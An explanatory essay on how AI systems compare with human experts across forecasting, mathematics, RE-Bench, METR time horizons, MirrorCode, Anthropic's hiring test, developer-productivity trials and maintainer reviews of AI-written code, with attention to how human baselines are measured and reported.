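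The Forecasting Research Institute reported a result from another benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It argued that AI systems overreact to prominent news. It also said that AI systems had not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it conceded that the sample was small. It cited the professionals' large leads at Metaculus as well, but those date from 2025 and earlier.

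Its better point is that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits what they can show. A question about 2036 might require quite different skills, and its answer would come too late to help evaluate today's models. Forecasting contests solve the problems of contamination and small samples, but their tasks also differ from real work in their own way.

### Solved problems as a proxy

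On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark, arguing that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Human solutions to famous problems nearly always contained new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. A company that rushes out a proof and moves on to the next problem may not improve anyone's understanding.

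This is an argument about construct validity. People can hardly solve hard problems without understanding them, so their success has been good evidence of understanding. Success may not be good evidence of understanding in a machine, as Chollet argued about chess programs.

A skeptic of the contest results might object that olympiad problems are short and tidy, and that the people who set them already know the answers. As late as June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had solved only six of ten unseen problems in First Proof, a test designed by mathematicians.

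Three months later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which many mathematicians consider the hardest in the subject. In November, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody chose these problems to suit a machine, and no training data contained their solutions, so a quirk of some contest's problem set cannot explain the results.

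*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in the Navier–Stokes work, as saying, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." The new evidence is stronger in one respect, because Deep Blue might have won a six-game match partly by luck, but nobody proves a theorem of this kind by luck. It is also weaker, because an open problem is not a head-to-head contest. There is no common time limit, and a company need not reveal how many other problems its system failed to solve.

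The medallists' statement begins by accepting that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, so further proofs by AI do not answer it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind offered a more relevant reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen argued that the idea of mathematical understanding has always changed with new tools, and that nobody mourns the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it.

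The comparison works when people already know what to ask, as when a sailor wants to know the ship's position and can read it off a screen. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people without the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know in the first place. A mathematician with a correct proof that nobody understands may not know what to ask next.

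## Timed comparisons with recruited experts

A public contest usually has one time limit, and its human scores come from whoever chose to enter. Researchers who want more control can recruit experts, as Epoch AI did for its FrontierMath contest at MIT. Researchers can then give the experts and the AI system the same tasks, computers and scoring program, vary the time allowed, and publish the full distribution of scores.

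### Seven research problems

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released RE-Bench, an early benchmark for timed comparisons between AI systems and recruited experts. It has seven machine-learning research tasks, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

| Task | Aim | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a training script faster without changing what it does | Running time |
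| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program for a graphics processor that computes running totals | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is in the wrong order | Prediction error |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Choose the best settings for a large training run after trying only much smaller ones | Prediction error |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, without division or exponentiation | Prediction error |
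| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a harness that helps GPT-3.5 solve contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

The tasks resemble heuristic contests because participants can always look for a better solution. The two speed tasks use the logarithm of the running time, so every halving improves the score equally, whether from 300 seconds to 150 or from 94 to 47.

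*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. METR allowed them to use AI tools, so they may have scored higher than unaided experts would have.

*Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems.

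Each expert attempt had an eight-hour limit, so the human figure for 32 hours must combine several attempts, for instance by taking the best of four people's results. The AI figures also combine attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which follows METR's method, describes a 32-hour budget as sixteen two-hour attempts, with only the best one counted. For the scaling task, Google DeepMind used the average, because the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

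The finding that people beat AI systems at 32 hours is based on the best result among several experts. One person working on a task for 32 hours might do better, because later hours would build on earlier ones, or worse, because that person might be a weak expert.

### Why a curve says more than a winner

Suppose a task's starting code scores 0 and a good solution scores 1. An agent reaches 0.4 after half an hour, 0.5 after two hours and 0.55 after eight. An expert spends most of the first two hours reading the code and scores only 0.1 by then, but reaches 0.7 after eight. The agent would win a two-hour contest with five times the expert's score but lose an eight-hour one.

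A curve of scores against time shows both results. It also shows when the expert overtakes the agent and how much each would gain from another hour. An employer could use it to choose the agent for a job due this afternoon and the expert for one due tomorrow.

A contest such as the AtCoder final compares humans and AI at only one time limit. Sakana AI's agent did better in four-hour contests than on problems from long ones in 2025, which suggests that humans overtake AI somewhere in between, but the contests had different entrants and problems. RE-Bench uses the same tasks at each time limit, so a change in the ranking is much more likely to be due to time.

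The curves depend on how the researchers count time. Sixteen two-hour attempts add up to 32 hours of work, but a company with enough processors can run them all at once and finish in two hours, while four experts working at the same time need eight hours to reach the same total. If the horizontal axis showed money instead, the curves might cross somewhere else or not at all.

### Where the crossing point is now

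METR still uses RE-Bench to test new models. It counts an attempt as a success if it at least matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page based on METR's published records, gives these success rates:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
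| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did at least as well as the average expert given a full working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The point at which experts overtake this model has therefore probably moved past eight hours.

The jump from 62% to 97% may exaggerate the improvement, though. If the pass mark is 0.60, going from a consistent score of 0.58 to a consistent 0.62 raises the success rate from zero to 100%. Progress was also uneven. METR published its results for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5 had half a year earlier.

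Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports scores relative to a human-written solution, which counts as 1. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. On the Optimize LLM Foundry task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access.

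The Stanford page's 35% success rate for Gemini 3 Pro is not directly comparable to Google DeepMind's 1.04, because the two use different human standards and different numbers of attempts. On most tasks, Google DeepMind counts only the best of sixteen attempts.

Nobody appears to have published a new curve with these models and newly recruited experts. It is unclear whether humans would still win at 32 hours, because a model that beats the average person at eight hours might still lose to the best of four people.

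### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works.

To find it, METR times people on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is

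p = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>β</sup>)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Kwa and colleagues put o3's horizon at 110 minutes. With β at 0.86, it would have an 80% chance on a 22-minute task and about a 22% chance on an eight-hour one.

The original set had 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the file most likely to contain a password to RE-Bench's eight-hour problems. Models' time horizons on these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's horizon.

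METR generally takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time for a task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and those who would have needed much longer are often among the failures. Excluding them makes the recorded time too short and the model's horizon too low.

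A bias in the opposite direction arises because the contractors METR hired had never seen the code before. When METR gave them real problems from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A maintainer fixed one problem, a missing-file error, in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A two-hour horizon is therefore better understood as two hours of a newcomer's work, as METR recommends.

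The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 has a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

A 110-minute horizon does not mean that o3 equals a person who has 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' horizon in the same way and got about 90 minutes, less than o3's, although METR was willing to pay contractors for up to eight hours per task. The researchers considered the 90-minute figure artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded success and speed, so a contractor who saw that a task would be slow could earn more by giving up and starting another.

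A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much a result can depend on the human data. It estimates the task length at which a model's success rate equals that of humans, which came out at 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate would fall to 35.9 minutes. The date at which models would match humans moved much less, from early to late 2026. The absurd range is a good reason not to use this measure, but the human data does have a real weakness.

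Long tasks are now the main problem for these comparisons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The paper put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from under three hours to over twelve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method as models come to solve most of the tasks. Fixing one mistake in the method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

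### MirrorCode and the missing engineer

In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR released *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of much longer tasks. In each task, a model must rebuild an entire existing program without access to its source code or the internet. The 25 programs include cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which are hidden from the model.

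One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed involved a rarely used command for date annotations. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), wrote that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

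The model's result is reliable because the program either passes the tests or doesn't, but the human time is an estimate. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, or about 6 to 49 times the model's 14 hours. Even the low estimate would have to be nearly six times too high for an engineer to match the model, so it is hard to doubt that the model was faster.

Estimating how long a task takes without watching people do it also loses much other information. METR's contractors failed nearly half of their attempts at much shorter tasks, and some engineers would presumably give up on gotree or deliver something with more than one fault. An estimate of how long success takes leaves out these outcomes. It also doesn't show progress over time, such as what an engineer would have working after 14 hours. And people doing the work might find a shortcut or a difficulty that the estimators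 never thought of.

Estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and asking more people won't correct an error they all share. Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, underestimated how long METR's contractors would take, especially on the easiest tasks. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, which the contractors had not.

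In a separate study of work on a software repository, Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each contributor's output would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimates were noisy, so Epoch took the median and sorted the results into broad groups. It warned that the study did not provide causal evidence because nobody had done the same work without AI.

Another weakness of MirrorCode as a comparison with people is that a model has probably seen the original programs' public source code in training, whereas an engineer might never have heard of gotree. Epoch AI screened for memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they showed signs of having memorised, which suggests that memorisation was not the main reason for success, though it may have helped.

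### A hiring test that the applicants' tools could pass

Companies also use timed tests to hire experts. In early 2024, Anthropic began giving a take-home test to applicants for its performance engineering team. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how the company's own models repeatedly made the test ineffective.

Hume built a simulator of an imaginary chip for AI calculations. Applicants had four hours to make a slow program for the chip finish in as few clock cycles as possible. They were allowed to use AI tools, as they would be at work. More than 1,000 people have completed the test. The first applicant to score far above the rest did excellent work once hired, and several of the team's best engineers were hired straight from university because of their test results.

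By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better if they had given the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle and started a second version of the test from that point. He also cut the limit to two hours, mainly because longer tests were hard to schedule.

The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory was too slow for any further improvement. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the memory limit, and at two hours it matched the best human result for that time.

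Both sides of that comparison had help. The best applicant used Claude 4 heavily, so the human score partly reflects a model's work. The model had a valuable hint that a better solution existed, and knowing this is often a large part of finding one. Anthropic later ran the model in a harness, and it beat the human two-hour result.

Hume's published results amount to a rough curve for the models. Fewer cycles are better.

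| Model | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Harness, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harness, 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harness, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Harness, 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved harness, many hours | 1,363 |

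Another nine and a half hours in the harness reduced the count by only about 6%, and the improved harness then reduced it by a further 8%. The fastest solution that any person had submitted without a time limit was still substantially better than all of these. As in the first RE-Bench results, the model was ahead at two hours but people eventually did better. Hume attributes part of this to people typically spending half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem.

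Anthropic therefore released the old test as an open challenge with no time limit, and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send their code and a résumé. The improved harness has since beaten that mark too. Anthropic has also released stronger models, including Opus 4.7, so humans may no longer lead even without a time limit.

For the replacement, Hume first tried a problem based on difficult work he had done at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it, probably because engineers on many kinds of chip have faced the same difficulty and written about it. He then tried puzzles that use a tiny, strange set of instructions, unlike anything in the job. The model failed those, and early scores correlate well with the quality of applicants' past work. But the old test seemed more valid because it resembled the job. Hume regrets losing that realism and writes that it may no longer be possible.

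His difficulty applies to research comparisons too. If researchers keep only the tasks on which people still beat the latest model, their selection guarantees that people will come out ahead. Kwa and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for selecting tasks this way, and METR tried to avoid it by writing its shortest tasks before any model had attempted them.

### What to report about the people

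Many benchmark reports give almost no detail about the people they compare models with. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had. Changing the time limit can reverse a result, as RE-Bench shows.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, and its rules on human baselines suit programming equally well. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them. It should also give statistics on their performance, explain any differences from the AI's test, and describe the test conditions, including which resources people could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared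 three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps.

METR's experience suggests that incentives and training also affect how experts perform. Its contractors sometimes gave up because of how it paid them. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they also spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A short practice session might have reduced that time.

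METR's original time-horizon study does rather well against this longer list:

| Item | METR's human times for the longer tasks |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 558 attempts, 286 of them successful |
| Recruitment | Paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Incentives | Bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others |
| Training | About five years' experience on average, but no familiarity with the particular code |
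| Tool access | AI tools allowed on RE-Bench and banned on the other tasks |
| Statistics | Geometric mean of successful times, with failures left out |

Because METR published these details, outsiders can see the weaknesses. The successes cover about 80 tasks, so each human time is based on three or four people on average. Because tool access differed, an "eight-hour" RE-Bench task and an eight-hour task from the rest of the set don't represent the same amount of human work. The incentives are the most serious fault and the easiest to fix. A new study could, for example, pay people for their time and add a bonus only for success. Anthropic's applicants had a stronger reason to try hard, since they wanted a job.

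### The cost of measuring people

The usual objection to timing recruited experts is the expense. METR's human data took 2,529 hours of work, which would cost about $250,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Longer tasks cost more. Timing three engineers on gotree would take 6 to 51 weeks of work in total by Epoch AI's estimate, or about $24,000 to $204,000 at the same rate, while the AI run it would be compared with cost $251. A newer model would probably be out before the engineers finished.

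This is a good argument against timing several people on every long task, but a weak one against timing them on any. Timing three engineers on two or three of MirrorCode's smaller programs would show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low, and researchers could correct the other estimates accordingly. People's speed at rebuilding gotree also won't change much between model releases, so the measurements would stay useful for years, provided the engineers work without AI.

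Contests can give researchers human data at little cost, and from far more teams than they could afford to recruit, because people enter for their own reasons. For *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), researchers added an AI track to a five-day online hacking contest in which 8,129 human teams had registered. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. The researchers used the finishing times of the top 1% of human teams to calculate a time horizon like METR's. These times are rougher than METR's because a team may have several members and may stop to sleep or work on another challenge.

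The cost of testing people also doesn't excuse poor reporting. Recording the time limit takes little effort, yet 48 of the 49 reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit left it out. The STREAM standard allows for cases where testing people isn't feasible. In those cases, developers should explain why, offer another point of reference and, if that is expert judgement, describe how they obtained it.

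## Contest results and everyday software work

OpenAI's wins in Tokyo in 2026 showed that an AI system can outscore the best contest programmers. Most paid programming, however, involves changing existing software, and an employer would want to know how much contest skill carries over to that work. Researchers have tested this fairly directly by timing programmers with and without AI, asking the people who run real projects to judge AI-written code, and counting what companies finish once their staff have coding agents.

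### A contest problem and a real change

Suppose the depot from the parcel problem runs on ten-year-old software, and a clerk reports that the daily list of matching pairs is sometimes too long. A programmer finds that the system records returned parcels twice. Removing the duplicates just before the program prints the list would take two lines of code and satisfy the clerk. But the billing program reads the same records, so some customers may be paying twice, and the warehouse staff may rely on the second record to see that a parcel has come back. The programmer has to check with the people who use the records before choosing a repair.

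| | Contest problem | Change to a large codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A complete statement with limits and an example | A description of a symptom, plus rules nobody wrote down |
| Automatic judging | Hidden tests or a scoring program decide everything | Tests cover part of the behaviour, and a person judges the rest |
| Existing code | Almost none | Sometimes more than a million lines |
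| Duration | Usually two to ten hours | Minutes to weeks, within a project that lasts for years |
| Later maintenance | None | Somebody must understand and repair the code |

Contest organisers write the statement and the tests together, so a program that passes is correct for the contest's purposes. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, call immediate judging on hidden tests a defining feature of these contests. However, OpenAI found that in benchmarks built from real projects, the problem description, the code that fixed the problem and the tests do not always match, because people wrote them while working together. Some of the tests accept only one repair when others would work equally well.

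Existing code makes a large difference to people too, which is why METR's contractors were much slower than the regular maintainers at fixing problems in METR's code.

Duration differs less than one might expect. Many real changes take an hour or two, far less than an AtCoder final.

Coding contests involve no maintenance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners who had reviewed code. They did not reject code just because an AI system had written it, but their willingness to review it depended partly on whether an identifiable person would maintain it once it was in the project.

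### METR's trial of experienced developers

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made good programmers faster at their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

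Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. They could use it on 136 tasks and not on 110. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any corrections a reviewer later asked for, so a developer gained nothing by submitting careless code quickly.

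Tasks took 34% longer on average when developers could use AI, but those tasks were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small.

The developers believed the opposite. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. The developers' misjudgment casts doubt on surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

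Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and the tools lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

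Several of these causes would hardly matter in a contest, where nobody has five years' experience with the problem. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which programmers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster. That task was much more like a contest problem, since it was small and self-contained, and the participants could see the automatic tests.

The trial compared tasks that developers did with AI to tasks they did without it. It did not measure an AI system against a person. A model could be better than most programmers at a task and still slow down an expert who has to check everything it writes.

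### Why the 19% figure is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to rely on them.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
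| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR believes the real speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

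A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out a few tasks that AI would greatly speed up. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will find no saving.

An outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives some support to this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the trial understated the effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each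 task had taken.

The tools have changed even more than the estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the original trial, hardly ever matched the average expert on RE-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always did. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which people were randomly assigned Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

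Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding tasks back. But both groups had AI, so we can't tell from the pilot how either would compare with unaided programmers. The pilot also measured a script's running time, which is the kind of clear score that contests use. Although the 19% slowdown is good evidence about early 2025, it is poor evidence about any tool on sale in late 2026.

### Code that passes its tests

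Training OpenAI's models for coding contests also raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. Automated tests grade both the benchmark and the contests, so METR (2026) asked maintainers of some of the projects whether they would accept the code.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge into the project's official code. Some were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or failed to fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests.

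METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. So maintainers disagree a good deal about what is acceptable. To allow for this, METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even on that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests.

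The models had one disadvantage in this comparison, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas the human changes had already been reviewed and revised. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, though they would normally require tests, and the human versions averaged only about 17 lines.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and later models may do much better. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs tested some later models on ten tasks from companies' private codebases, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are very few, but an advantage of private code is that the solutions are not on the public internet.

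Maintainers still complain about AI-written code. Lamb (2026), the author of *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source tool for querying data. He still sees a lot of AI-written code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause. The number of proposed changes waiting for a decision rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted twelve in under three hours.

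Complaints like these are weak evidence about what the best models can do. Lamb thinks most of the new proposals came from short prompts, with little or no checking by a person. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that projects rarely merged changes their maintainers had labelled as "slop", but that result was almost inevitable in a sample of code that maintainers disliked. The complaints do show that writing a plausible change now takes much less work than judging one. Contests don't have this problem because a computer judges the entries.

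### The case that contest skill carries over

Companies no longer need a special model to win a coding contest. OpenAI's 2025 informatics olympiad entry used general-purpose models, and its 2026 AtCoder model was comparable to one it was about to sell. Customers use such models for ordinary programming. The ability to invent algorithms that no finalist found would probably also help a model find a fault in a billing program.

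Models have also succeeded on tasks far longer than any contest problem. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit, a large program that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer weeks to reproduce. The task still resembled a contest because the original program served as an exact specification and automatic tests checked the copy. So length alone is no longer much of an obstacle when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result.

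The leading AI companies rely on these models themselves, and AI now writes most of their code. METR spent 11 weeks studying the effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. If that is right, the models' work at these companies is far more useful than winning contests.

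The estimate is uncertain, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning.

### More code, but not as much more software

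The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of useful work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 companies up to March 2026. They compared changes in output at companies that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. This comparison isolates the effect of the tools if output would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

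After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of tasks they finished did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the changes back for revision.

Mert Demirer and two other economists found larger gains with a similar pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180% but released only 30% more software. App stores received more releases, though people did not download more apps or write more reviews.

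The models' code is probably not good enough yet, and companies have probably not yet reorganised their work around a much faster supply of code. The extra revisions in Chen and Stratton's data suggest a problem with quality, but even perfect code would have to wait for review if the same number of people had to read it. A company that wants the full benefit of AI will need to speed up reviewing, and a contest win is no evidence that a model can judge whether someone else's change belongs in a project.

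### Verifiable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

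A plausible reason for such a gap is that automatic tests can reward a model millions of times during training, while people can't supply judgement on that scale. If so, contest skill should carry over best to work that has good tests, such as making a program faster or copying its exact behaviour, and worst to decisions about what a program ought to do.

METR's (2026) evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 fits this account. METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

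Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models' successors still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

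These results are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and find that they improved more slowly than on verifiable ones. METR's maintainer study came close. Scores from maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than automated test scores, but METR considered this only weak evidence because the result depended on which models the study included. Human results would also help, because reviewers reject many papers by people too, and some new employees might not meet Epoch AI's standard either.

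### Contest scores and software scores

The correlation between models' contest scores and their scores on software tasks is more informative when the models were released at about the same time. Across many models, from GPT-4o to those of late 2026, the correlation would almost certainly be high, but this would mean little because newer models are better at nearly everything.

GPT-6 Astra got full marks on Vals AI's olympiad programming problems, but it ranks behind Fable 5.1 on two measures of software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares the models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering. That three-point gap is not trivial, since GPT-6 Astra leads OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6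 Sol by four points overall. Specific Labs also ranked Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on its private codebases.

OpenAI's next model is similarly uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from eleven professional fields but called it bad at software engineering. So a model can be the best at one kind of difficult problem and only second or third best at practical programming. Skill at difficult problems could still transfer substantially to software work, since all of these models are far better at it than those of 2024.

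Employers have long acted as if contest results predict how well human programmers will do at work. Pan and colleagues note that technology companies actively recruit medallists, but this does not show that medallists do better work. Google initially found that contest experience predicted worse performance, but the effect disappeared with more data. Anthropic's hiring test provides somewhat better evidence, because it resembled a short heuristic contest and high scorers did well once hired. But Anthropic had designed the test to resemble the job, and most contest problems do not resemble it.

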